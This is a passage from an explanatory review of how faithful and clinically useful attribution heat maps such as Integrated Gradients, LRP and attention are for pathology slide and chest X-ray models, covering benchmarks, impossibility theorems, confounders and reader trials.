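The ranking changed with the task and the type of model. Single did best in regression and with attention-based and Mamba-based models, and LRP did best with Transformers. For a Transformer that predicted survival in kidney cancer, LRP had a mean rank of 1.4, against 2.3 for Single. For an attention-based model of the deficiency score, Single had a mean rank of 1.5, against 2.1 for LRP, although the difference in their areas was negligible. A method can rank first on most slides by a tiny margin, so a mean rank should always appear with an effect size.

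IG did clearly worse than Single and LRP in classification, and the paper doesn't establish why. The choice of which output to explain may have contributed, since IG explained a logit and Single used the softmax probability. But LRP also explained a logit and did well.

On Camelyon16, the metastasis task, the team found no significant differences among IG, attention, squared gradients and gradient times input when the model used attention pooling. With the Mamba-based model, they found none among IG, attention and squared gradients. These were the only two settings in which a leading method did not significantly outperform the weaker group. The team attributes this to the simplicity of the task, because almost any method will find the tumour patches when a few of them decide the label and the model attends to them. Studies that validate their maps only on Camelyon16 therefore provide little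 evidence about harder tasks.

The team recommends IG as an alternative when Single and LRP would take too much effort to implement, and advises researchers to run the test on their own models. The results support using IG with a zero baseline, but they can't show that zero is the best baseline, because the benchmark included no other. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* varied the baseline in its MIL-AIC comparison and found almost no difference.

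### The 2024 version and its different result for Transformers

The benchmark extends the 2024 *xMIL* paper by Hense and colleagues, which introduced this form of patch flipping. *xMIL* removed patches only from highest to lowest score and recorded the probability of the correct class on slides that the model had classified correctly. A lower area under the probability curve is better. The paper covered the same four classification tasks, using embeddings from an older encoder, CTransPath.

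| Task | Attention model: random | IG | LRP | Transformer: random | IG | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastases (Camelyon16) | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Lung cancer subtype | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| HPV infection | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| *TP53* mutation | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.24 |

IG was far better than random on every task with the attention model, but no better than random on three of the four tasks with the Transformer. For *TP53* it was worse than random, because removing the patches that IG scored highest left the Transformer more confident than removing patches at random did.

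Two years later, IG ranked well above attention and gradient times input with Transformers too. The encoders, tasks and number of removal orders had all changed, and the Transformer design may have too, so it is hard to say which change explains the result. Together, the two papers suggest that a good result for IG on one Transformer does not carry over to another. A poor approximation of the integral could also produce a near-random map, so it makes sense to check the completeness gap before concluding that the method is at fault.

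Hense and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew what a correct explanation would be. They made bags of 30 images of handwritten digits and labelled each bag by a fixed rule. In one task, a bag was positive if it contained more different digits from the set 4, 6 and 8 than from the set 5, 7 and 9. An explanation should give positive scores to the first set, negative scores to the second and scores near zero to the other digits. The team measured how well each method separated these groups, with 1 being perfect. For the attention model, IG scored 0.93, LRP 0.91, Single 0.89 and attention 0.45, while random scores got 0.42. With a Transformer, IG fell to 0.82 and LRP rose to 0.92.

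In another task, a bag was positive if it contained two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 3 counted as evidence only if a 2 or a 4 was also present. IG scored 0.75 with the attention model and 0.72 with the Transformer, against 0.54 for random scores. IG, LRP and Single all scored lower here than on the task with fixed positive and negative digits. Real biomarkers may also depend on combinations of tissue. These scores measure faithfulness only to the extent that the models had learned the rules. The models' AUCs were 0.97 and 0.98 on the first task but 0.88 and 0.92 on the second, so some apparent errors in the maps may have come from the models.

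### What replaces a deleted pixel

A deletion test has to replace the removed pixels with something, such as black, grey, noise or a blurred copy of the image, because an image network needs a value for every pixel. *Back to the Baseline* shows that this choice can determine which attribution method scores best.

The paper applied more than 15 attribution methods to a network trained on photographs and scored them with the deletion test, which replaces the most important pixels first. The ranking of the methods changed substantially depending on which of 11 replacement values the test used. The same happened with a vision Transformer, an image network built from attention layers.

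They also prove that, for linear models, IG and gradient times input are among the methods with the best possible deletion score when the replacement value is zero. If the test instead adds uniform noise to the pixels, the plain gradient is optimal. For example, take *F* = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ at the input (1, 5). Setting *x*₁ to zero changes the output by 3, and setting *x*₂ to zero changes it by 5, so *x*₂ matters more. But adding 0.5 to *x*₁ changes the output by 1.5, and adding 0.5 to *x*₂ changes it by 0.5, so by this measure *x*₁ matters more. IG with a zero baseline scores the inputs 3 and 5, which equal the changes from setting them to zero. The gradient scores them 3 and 1, which are proportional to the changes from adding 0.5. A test that deletes pixels by setting them to zero therefore favours attributions with a zero baseline.

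The insertion test works in the other direction, starting with an image made entirely of replacement values and adding the most important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data. A method could therefore score well by quickly making the image look normal to the network, regardless of what the network relied on for real photographs.

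A good replacement has to remove information without producing an unnatural image, and none of the standard replacements did both. For most of them, the network confidently predicted some class even when the whole image consisted of replacement values. Filling the gap with a generative model can leave the evidence in the image. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model replaces deleted snow with more snow. A generator that fills a hole in a tumour with more tumour would do the same. The paper's proposed replacement is an image optimised so that the input to the network's last layer is zero. This gave a better compromise, but each network needs its own image.

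### A lymph node study with pixel deletion

Rahnfeld, Naouar and colleagues (2025) used insertion and deletion on Camelyon16 in *A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification*. Their vision Transformer classified one patch of 256 by 256 pixels at a time, so their maps show which parts of a patch mattered, in much finer detail than a slide map with one score per patch. The test set had 17,343 patches from 38 slides with tumour. They masked areas by turning them black.

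Besides IG, the comparison included attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, and two methods that remove parts of the image. RISE masks random regions many times and gives a region a high score if the output tends to be high when that region is visible. ViT-Shapley trains a second network to estimate each region's average effect on the output over many combinations of visible regions. The table shows averages over slides.

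| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.774 | 0.769 |
| IG | 0.856 | 0.646 |
| Attention rollout, with residuals | 0.856 | 0.441 |
| RISE, binomial masks | 0.983 | 0.229 |
| ViT-Shapley | 0.974 | 0.187 |

IG was only slightly better than random. When the team compared averages per slide, the difference in insertion was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06). It was significant when they counted every patch separately, but the team acknowledges that patches from one slide are not independent.

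The pathologist's opinion differed from the metrics. IG highlighted individual tumour cells, and the team found its maps visually coherent, although they missed many other tumour cells. Attention rollout produced scattered bright dots, some of them in the background, but scored better than IG on the deletion test of faithfulness.

The scores also favour RISE and ViT-Shapley, because these methods measure importance by masking parts of the image, as the tests do. Rahnfeld and colleagues point this out and add that a model may rely on another tumour cell when the first one disappears. The prediction then hardly changes, even if the first cell was the main reason for it. The tumour probability averaged 0.77 while random parts of the patches turned black, which illustrates how much redundancy there is.

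In both the study and the 2026 benchmark, methods that run the model on altered inputs do well and IG ranks below them. Attention was near random in much of the benchmark but matched or beat IG in the study. The dataset may explain part of this difference, since the benchmark also found no clear difference between attention and IG in two of its Camelyon16 settings.

### Whether removing patches avoids the problem

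Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that patch flipping needs no replacement value because a MIL model can handle bags of different sizes. They can remove patches without creating an input unlike the training data.

There is good evidence that models can tolerate the random removal of patches from a slide. Hense and colleagues trained their models on random samples of 2,048 patches per slide, so a slide with patches missing is a familiar input. Removing patches at random left the Transformers' average probability for the correct class between 0.94 and 1.00. The number of patches alone evidently had little effect, whereas blacking out pixels does much more damage to an image.

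However, patch flipping doesn't remove patches at random. Towards the end, the bag may contain only tumour or only fat, unlike any random sample of a normal slide. The slides in *xMIL* had about 10,500 patches on average, so roughly the last fifth of the removals also left bags smaller than those used in training.

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from the smallest bags. The Transformer that misclassified the head and neck tumour in the HPV example scored the whole slide close to 0, but when Hense and colleagues ran it on each patch alone, every patch scored between 0.95 and 0.97. They saw this on various slides and concluded that single-patch bags may be uninformative for this task. The model's output on a tiny bag is evidently a poor guide to its output on a whole slide. Mamba-based models pose a further difficulty, because each removal gives some patches new neighbours in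 the sequence.

The claim is therefore mostly right for the first removals and less so for the last ones. Averaging over two orders doesn't solve this, because both orders end with small, unusual bags. The SRG score was designed to make rankings depend less on the replacement value, but *Back to the Baseline* tested more methods and replacements and found that the rankings still varied. Researchers could report the area over the first half of the removals alongside the full area. If the ranking of methods changes between the two, the result depends on the small bags.

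### Randomising the model

Another test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and keeps the input the same. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised networks layer by layer, starting at the output, and found that some popular methods still produced similar maps. The result became a standard objection to attribution maps, including those from IG.

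Much of the effect for IG arises because the method multiplies by the input. In an image of a white digit on black, a black baseline makes the background's attributions zero whatever the network's weights, so the digit's outline remains visible however the weights are randomised. Sundararajan and Taly made this point in a reply the same year. They also objected that the comparison had ignored the signs of the attributions. When they kept the signs and left out the pixels that the baseline sets to zero, the maps from trained and random networks were uncorrelated.

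In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) blame single-colour baselines for IG's failure of the randomisation test. When they repeated the test on handwritten digits, the digit stayed visible in the IG maps after randomisation. Expected gradients maps changed more but still roughly showed the digit's shape. Their method uses a generative network to create a counterfactual baseline from another class. For instance, when the method is used to explain why a digit is a 0 and not a 6, the baseline keeps the strokes that the two digits share. IG with this baseline passed the test.

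The classifier takes part in training the generative network, so randomising the classifier changes the baseline, which changes the map. When Shih and colleagues trained a generative network without the classifier, the baselines looked similar, but the maps no longer changed when the classifier was randomised. The method therefore passed the test because its baseline depends on the model, and the pass is little evidence that IG itself had become more faithful.

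Other replies question the test itself. Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the choice of tasks had confounded the results. For example, when the image is a digit on an empty background, a map can highlight only the digit. Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that uninformative maps made of unrelated pixel values can score very well, because they change completely when the model is randomised. They also found that strong signals in the lower layers tend to remain strong after the upper layers are randomised, so even a perfect explanation should stay partly the same. The test can expose a method that ignores the model altogether, but it is a poor way to rank methods.

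In slide maps, a zero baseline doesn't produce an outline, because few embedding entries are exactly zero. But the encoder gives similar tissue similar embeddings, so even a pooling model with random weights will tend to give similar scores to patches of similar tissue, and its map may separate tumour from stroma. A map that follows the anatomy is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything. Randomising the pooling model and prediction head while keeping the encoder unchanged would show how much of the pattern comes from the embeddings alone.

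### The impossibility theorem

Patch flipping measures how a method performs on particular models. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (*PNAS*, 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues examine what anyone can safely infer from an attribution. They conclude that IG and SHAP can be no better than random guessing for answering some questions about a model.

The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear, as IG is, and that the possible models form a moderately rich class. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* states that neural networks easily satisfy this second condition. The user wants to infer from the attributions how the model behaves, for example whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output.

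One feature is enough to show the idea. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and two models:

- *f*(*x*) = *x*, which rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- *g*(*x*) = 4*x* up to *x* = 0.5 and 3 − 2*x* after that, which rises to 2 and then falls to 1.

Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so by completeness the attribution is 1 for both. But a small increase in *x* raises *f* and lowers *g*. Anyone who sees only the attribution has to predict the same direction of change for both models, so they will be right about one and wrong about the other, which is no better on average than guessing. Adding more integration steps wouldn't help, because the attribution of 1 is already exact.

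An attribution of zero can mislead in the same way. If the output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 as the amount of ink in a patch increases, a heavily marked patch gets an attribution of 0, even though wiping off some of the ink would change the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues give detecting reliance on a watermark as an example task, along with finding how a person's income affects the predicted probability of defaulting on a loan.

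These failures require a model that is nonlinear between the baseline and the input. For a linear model, the signs of a non-zero attribution and of the feature's change from baseline together give the direction of the effect. The theorem shows that attributions can fail, but doesn't give the share of trained slide models for which they do. Bilodeau and colleagues report that it applies to neural networks on real data, but the good patch-flipping results for IG show that IG scores can still be informative about a particular model.

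In the example, the attribution correctly shows that returning the feature to its baseline would lower the output by 1 in both models, but it is a mistake to use it to answer a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on suitably changed inputs, which they prove can do better than IG or SHAP. Two extra runs, at 0.9 and 1.1, are enough to tell the models apart, since *f* gives 0.9 and 1.1 while *g* gives 1.2 and 0.8. For a suspected pen mark, a researcher can remove the marked patches and see whether the prediction changes. This takes seconds on most slides and tests the suspicion more directly than any heat map.

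### Maps from retrained models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, which is unrelated to the completeness of IG. They checked their work with 305 theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

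If two features always have the same value, a model can put all its weight on either one and make identical predictions. Which one it uses may depend on the random numbers at the start of training. If so, a ranking of features that stays the same across training runs can't be faithful to every model.

Patch scores avoid part of this problem. If two entries of an embedding are always equal, the model can divide its weight between them in any way without changing their summed attribution. But the problem remains when tissue features occur together. If a tumour type nearly always comes with inflammation, one training run may produce a model that relies on the tumour cells and another may produce one that relies on the lymphocytes. The two models could be equally accurate but have very different maps.

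*Signal or noise?*, a study of heart recordings, trained models on the same data with different random seeds and compared their attribution maps. All the models performed well, but the correlation between their maps averaged only 0.52. Even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, a simple task, it was 0.57. The study relates this to implementation invariance, but that axiom applies only to models that compute the same function. The maps may differ because these models compute different functions.

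Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models, which makes the feature ranking more stable and gives interchangeable features similar scores. The average is useful for a researcher who wants to know which features tend to predict an outcome, but a hospital checking the one model it uses still has to explain that model.

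## What a map can support in a medical setting

People use heat maps to support medical claims of different strengths. The weakest claim is that the model used a particular region. It takes more evidence to show that the region contains the known sign of a disease, and more still to show that the model relied on this sign rather than something else in the same place. The strongest claim is that the map helps a clinician make better decisions.

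### The model used this region

Patch flipping tests this claim, and IG with a zero baseline has done well on it in recent slide models. Most of those results are averages, though, and a pathologist looks at one slide at a time. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues plotted scores for individual slides for two of their models, one for the homologous recombination deficiency score and one for survival in kidney cancer. IG's faithfulness score was much higher than random for almost every slide, while attention was no better than random on many of them. For these two models, a pathologist can reasonably conclude that the model used the tissue in a bright area of an IG map.

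*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) also evaluates maps of brain scans and chest X-rays by how closely they track the model's predictions, arguing that a map alone is not enough to explain a model.

Even a well-supported claim of this kind is narrow. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chest tube. Doctors insert these tubes to drain a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, so a tube on an X-ray implies the condition. A network can score well by detecting tubes, and a map that highlights the tube would be correct. But the network might miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

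### The region contains the disease

The best-known tests of this claim used chest X-rays. Arun and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumothorax in one public collection of X-rays and pneumonia in another. The training labels recorded only whether an image showed the condition, but the images also came with outlines or boxes marking its location, so the team could check whether maps from eight attribution methods highlighted the right area. The test sets included 246 images with pneumothorax and 601 with pneumonia.

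They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve. Lowering the threshold for highlighting a pixel makes a map cover more of the diseased area, but usually more healthy tissue too. The area under the curve summarises this trade-off, and a perfect map scores 1.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst attribution method (smoothed IG) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
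| Best attribution method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average mask is the average of all the marked areas in the training and validation images, so it is the same for every patient and shows only where the disease usually appears. IG scored below it on both conditions, and the difference was significant for pneumothorax. A doctor would have learned more about the location of a pneumothorax from the average mask than from the IG map. For pneumonia, IG maps from the trained network located the disease no better than IG maps from a network with random weights (*p* = 0.83). The team also tested whether maps changed when they randomised the weights, and whether they stayed similar across retrained networks and different architectures. IG was the only method that failed every criterion on both datasets.

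The scatter of IG's pixel values was probably part of the problem. XRAI, the best method, builds on IG by adding up attributions over regions of the image. Patch scores also add up attributions over an area, so slide maps may suffer less from scatter than these X-ray maps did. But XRAI failed the randomisation test too, so some of its success may have come from how it divides up an image.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared IG and six other methods with radiologists on 10 findings in 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined the findings as a reference, and three others marked the same images independently to show how well people do. The study measured the overlap between a map's highlighted area and the reference outline, and the hit rate, which is how often the map's brightest point falls inside the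 outline. These measures can disagree. One map of fluid around the lung had an overlap of only 0.078 but still scored a hit.

Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from a late layer of the network, generally did better than IG and the other methods, so the team used it for the main comparison. In the July 2022 version of the paper, its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% worse than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. It did worst on findings that were small or had complex shapes. It had better overlap than the radiologists on two findings, collapsed lung and consolidated lung, where the radiologists often disagreed with one another about boundaries. The radiologists' best average overlap was 0.720, for an enlarged heart.

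Accurate predictions did not guarantee accurate maps. The network detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point on the map was on the device in only 36% of cases. Saporta and colleagues suspect that low resolution partly explains this, since Grad-CAM's map is a 14 by 14 grid stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. IG doesn't have this limit, but its maps were so speckled that they smoothed them over windows of 100 pixels before measuring overlap.

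Both studies leave open whether the map or the model was at fault. As Saporta and colleagues explain, a map can match a radiologist's outline poorly either because the model relies on the wrong area or because the map misrepresents a model that relies on the right one. They call the second case the "nightmare scenario", because a hospital might reject a sound model. Good agreement is also ambiguous. In the lung scans of Kapoor and colleagues, for example, the baseline itself favoured dense tissue such as tumour.

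More recent results for X-rays are no better. In the 2025 comparison by Geiger and colleagues, most of IG's attribution on chest X-rays fell outside the diseased area with every baseline. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025) tested Grad-CAM on three sets of 3D scans. A radiologist who rated the maps blind found that 37 of 150 highlighted the correct slice of the scan, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. On tissue slides, Li and colleagues' maps overlapped with pathologists' outlines of metastases, but this is little evidence for IG because the maps didn't use it.

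If the aim is to show where the disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate it. In their tests, networks trained this way beat every attribution method on both conditions. But someone has to mark thousands of images first, which is expensive for tumours and impossible for a mutation that no pathologist can see.

### A test against gene activity

Spatial transcriptomics measures the activity of many genes at thousands of points across a piece of tissue, so it can show where a molecular signal is without relying on a pathologist's opinion. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used it to check slide maps for two genes in breast cancer: *FASN*, which makes an enzyme that produces fatty acids, and *ERBB2*, which makes the HER2 protein.

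The researchers had measurements of gene activity for only four slides, so they cut each slide into squares of up to 10 by 10 patches and treated every square as a separate bag. The label of a bag was the gene's total activity in that square. They trained a Transformer on the squares from three slides, computed maps for the squares of the fourth, and reassembled these into a map of the whole slide. They never gave the model the activity of an individual patch. They then correlated the patch scores with the measured activity.

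| Gene | Slides | Correlation for LRP, IG and Single |
|---|---|---|
| *FASN* | Three slides | 0.54 to 0.78 |
| *FASN* | Fourth slide | Moderate for IG and Single, but not for LRP |
| *ERBB2* | Two slides | 0.37 to 0.64 |
| *ERBB2* | Third slide | 0.29 to 0.35 |
| *ERBB2* | Fourth slide | 0.15 to 0.16 |

Attention maps had lower correlations for both genes. These results are the best evidence so far that an IG map of a slide can follow a molecular signal that nobody marked for the model. But four slides are very few, and the team chose two genes for which it could train a good model. The squares also make the task easier, because one label covers at most 100 patches, while a normal slide label may cover 10,000.

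The correlations may also overstate how well the maps locate activity inside a square. Suppose one square has two patches with activities of 8 and 12, and another has two with activities of 1 and 3. A map that scores both patches 10 in the first square and 2 in the second contains no information about position within either square. Its correlation with the measurements is still 0.93, because it captures the difference between the squares, which the model learned from its labels. Attention would gain less from this effect, because its weights add up to the same total in every square. Computing the correlation separately within each square would show how much of the result comes from locating activity within squares.

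Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues suggest running such a check before a hospital uses a model that predicts a molecular marker. If the maps match the measurements, researchers could use the maps on large collections of slides for which spatial transcriptomics would be too expensive.

### The model used the right feature

A map can highlight the correct tissue even when the model relies on the wrong property of it. For example, maps for a network that recognises cancer by irregular nuclei and for one that recognises a hospital's dark stain could both highlight nuclei, because haematoxylin stains nuclei.

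*An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification* (2026) concludes from its IG and Grad-CAM++ maps that "the model attends to diagnostically relevant structures". The IG maps highlight the edges of nuclei and dense spots of chromatin, and the Grad-CAM++ maps highlight areas crowded with tumour cells. These maps support a claim about location, but they don't show whether the network uses the shape of the nuclei or how dark they are. The two methods also don't provide independent evidence, because both are gradient-based and were applied to the same network.

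Some misleading cues have no specific location. A laboratory's stain, a scanner's colours and the thickness of a section affect every patch on a slide. If one hospital treats most of the advanced cases, a model can learn to recognise that hospital. Arun and colleagues describe a similar cue in radiology, where the look of an X-ray from a portable machine suggests that the patient is already in hospital and so more likely to have pneumonia. Saporta and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network predicted hip fractures from confounding patient and healthcare variables.

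IG can attribute most of a prediction to a cue such as stain darkness while the map highlights the tumour. For example, a model might score each of four patches by adding its tumour evidence to the darkness of its stain, then average the scores. Two slides each have one patch with tumour evidence of 1 and three with 0. Hospital A's stain adds 2 to every patch's score, and hospital B's adds nothing.

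| | Patch 1 (tumour) | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, IG scores | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Hospital B, IG scores | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both, after min-max normalisation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The stain accounts for 2.0 of hospital A's total of 2.25, or 89%. After min-max normalisation, both maps show a single bright patch on the tumour, and a pathologist would approve of either. The original scores show that something is wrong, because patches without tumour should not all contribute 0.5, but a pathologist could not tell from the scores that the stain is the reason.

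Maps also don't show interactions between inputs. A marker might depend on tumour cells and lymphocytes occurring together, as in the function *x*₁ × *x*₂. With both inputs at 1 and a zero baseline, IG gives each a score of 0.5. It gives the same scores for 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, in which the two contribute separately. Yet if the lymphocytes disappear, the product falls to 0 and the sum to 0.5. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues acknowledge that all six methods in their benchmark have this limitation and suggest extending methods that score combinations of inputs to slide models.

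The usual way to test for a confounder is to hold it constant and see whether the model still works. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind for WISE-BRCA, their model of inherited *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* mutations. In their main cohort, carriers and non-carriers were similar in age, tumour size, lymph node status and receptor status, so the model could not have gained much from recognising any of these. They also tested it within types of breast cancer. Among triple-negative tumours, the AUC for individual slides was between 0.656 and 0.722 in the three patient groups, compared with 0.783 to 0.807 for all tumours. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater variety of triple-negative tumours. These subgroup figures are a more useful warning to a hospital than a heat map could be, whatever caused the drop.

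### The tonsil slides

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues found a possible confounder when they used LRP to examine what their Transformer model relied on to predict HPV infection in head and neck tumours. The model had an AUC of 0.90. In their benchmark, LRP was more faithful than IG for Transformers.

For each HPV-positive slide, the researchers took the 10% of patches with the highest LRP scores. Software then identified the cells in these patches and recorded whether each cell was in the tumour, at its border or outside it. This gave each slide a profile of the tissue the model used as evidence for infection. On average, about half of the cells were tumour cells inside the tumour, and 18% were inflammatory cells inside it. A clustering algorithm sorted the slides into four groups and one outlier.

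In one group, inflammatory cells inside the tumour made up 44% of the selected cells. A pathologist confirmed that lymphocytes had infiltrated these tumours, which is a known sign of HPV. In another group, the high-scoring patches contained many inflammatory cells outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil. HPV-related tumours often arise in the tonsil, and healthy tonsil is full of lymphocytes, so the model may have learned to recognise the tonsil.

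Recognising the tonsil would raise the model's accuracy on a mixed collection of head and neck tumours, but it would not help a doctor who already knows where the biopsy came from and wants to know whether the tumour has HPV. A model that relies on the site would tend to label all tonsil tumours positive. Testing the model only on tonsil tumours, with and without HPV, would show how much it depends on the site. The published grouping cannot show this because it covers only HPV-positive slides.

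The heat maps alone would not have exposed the problem, because a bright area of lymphocytes looks much like the known sign of HPV. The team noticed the pattern only after counting the cells and checking where each tumour came from.

In another group, tumour cells made up 74% of the cells in the high-scoring patches. A pathologist found none of the usual signs of HPV in five of this group's slides, which looked more like HPV-negative tumours, with few lymphocytes and a lot of keratin. The team suggests that the model may have found a pattern that pathologists don't know about. The model may instead have used another confounder, such as the hospital that supplied the slide. The cell counts don't show which explanation is right, and because the dataset has so few positive cases, adding more may change the groups themselves.

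### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues warn that people interpret heat maps this way whether or not the maps reflect the model. This is easy to do with cancer tissue because almost every part of it has some known connection with the disease. An observer can take highlighted tumour cells as a sign that the model has recognised the cancer, and highlighted stroma or immune cells as a sign that it has recognised the tumour's environment. If the observer could find a plausible explanation for any map, finding one does not test whether the map reflects the model.

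Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide for the same reason. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation highly, but in the X-ray tests the method located disease no better than the average mask.

Counting cells in the high-scoring patches, as in the HPV study, replaces an impression with a number. Some bias remains, since researchers still choose which cells to count and how to explain the result. A stricter approach would be to write down in advance which tissue the map should highlight and which result would count against the model. Researchers could also mix in maps from a model with random weights and ask pathologists to pick out the real ones. If the pathologists find the random maps just as convincing, their approval of the real ones means little.

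### The map improves a decision

Only a trial with human readers can test this claim directly. The best-known such trial for IG concerns diabetic retinopathy, the condition in the method's first medical example. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) asked 10 ophthalmologists to grade 1,796 photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes. They worked without help, with the model's predicted grades, or with the predicted grades and an IG heat map. The table shows how well they identified moderate or worse disease, with 95% confidence intervals.

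| Help given | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) |
| Predicted grades and IG map | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) |

Most of the benefit came from the grades. By these figures, in a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have moderate or worse disease, the grades would help readers find about 8 more of those 100 patients but cause about 5 more false alarms. Adding the map would help them find about 1 more patient and cause about 5 further false alarms. The confidence intervals of the two assisted conditions overlap, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

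The study found a clearer difference when it separated patients with retinopathy from those without it. Grades and maps together improved accuracy for patients with the disease (*p* < 0.001) but reduced accuracy for those without it (*p* = 0.006). One plausible explanation is that a map highlights some part of every eye, so a reader who trusts it may mistake a harmless mark on a healthy retina for a lesion. The abstract reports no test of this explanation, but readers could make the same mistake with a slide map that always has a brightest patch.

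*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier stage of the same work, with nine readers and 1,804 images. On eyes with disease, the readers chose the exact grade 47.5% of the time without help, 56.9% with the predicted grades, and 61.5% with both the predicted grades and the map. The model alone was correct 57.5% of the time. The maps helped most when the model was uncertain, when the photograph was poor, and when severe disease had signs that readers often missed, such as scars from laser treatment. A hospital could therefore show the map only in such cases, which might keep much of the benefit and spare healthy patients some of the harm. The published results do not test this policy.

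In Google's announcement of the study, *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, Sayres and Krause (2018) report that the predicted scores and heat maps significantly increased doctors' accuracy and confidence, but they don't mention the harm for patients who had no retinopathy. Both of their worked examples compare unaided readers with readers who saw only the predicted grades, so neither shows what the heat map added.

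The readers became more confident with help, but this is useful only if their confidence rises more when they are right than when they are wrong. They also took longer over each image, although they sped up during the experiment, most of all when they used the maps.

Evidence of this kind is scarce in pathology. In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* (2025), physicians from the pathology department of the University Hospital of Augsburg evaluated several kinds of explanation map for Gleason grading, which measures how aggressive a prostate cancer looks. Acceptance matters if a hospital wants its staff to use a tool, but doctors can accept a map and still make as many mistakes. To show that IG patch maps help pathologists, a trial would need the three conditions of the retinopathy study and enough healthy slides to detect any harm.

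### Single decisions and whole models

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanation methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. They recommended validating the model thoroughly instead. The localisation studies support their argument for X-rays. Saporta and colleagues similarly judged the maps "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". They added that wrong maps could worsen automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine, and could also make users lose trust in a correct model.

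Defenders of heat maps mostly have a different use in mind. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues want to find faults in models and form hypotheses about biology, and Saporta and colleagues agree that the maps have helped people develop and understand models. Researchers doing this work can look at hundreds of slides, so one misleading map does less damage. A hypothesis also gets a second test before anyone acts on it. If the HPV model has found an unknown sign of infection, other researchers can look for that sign in new patients.

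The two positions are compatible, but the case for using maps to find faults is weaker than it first appears. A map that highlights a pen mark is a good reason to investigate a model, but a model may still be at fault when its map highlights only tumour, because a hospital's stain can drive the prediction without showing up as a bright area. Tests on patients from other hospitals can catch this kind of fault. Yang and colleagues combined WISE-BRCA with data from health records and reported an AUC of 0.925 in one cohort and 0.845 and 0.833 in two others. A doctor can better judge how far to trust the combined model from these figures than from its heat maps.

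A map's value for a single patient depends on whether someone can check what it highlights. When a map marks a possible metastasis, a pathologist can zoom in and base the diagnosis on the cells themselves. The map saves some searching, and a false alarm wastes a few seconds if the pathologist recognises it. When a model predicts a *BRCA* mutation, the pathologist cannot tell from the highlighted patch whether the mutation is there. A genetic test can settle the question, which is why Yang and colleagues propose using their model to choose whom to test. No test can check a survival prediction on the day of the decision, so a doctor who relied on a convincing map could not find out in time that it was wrong.
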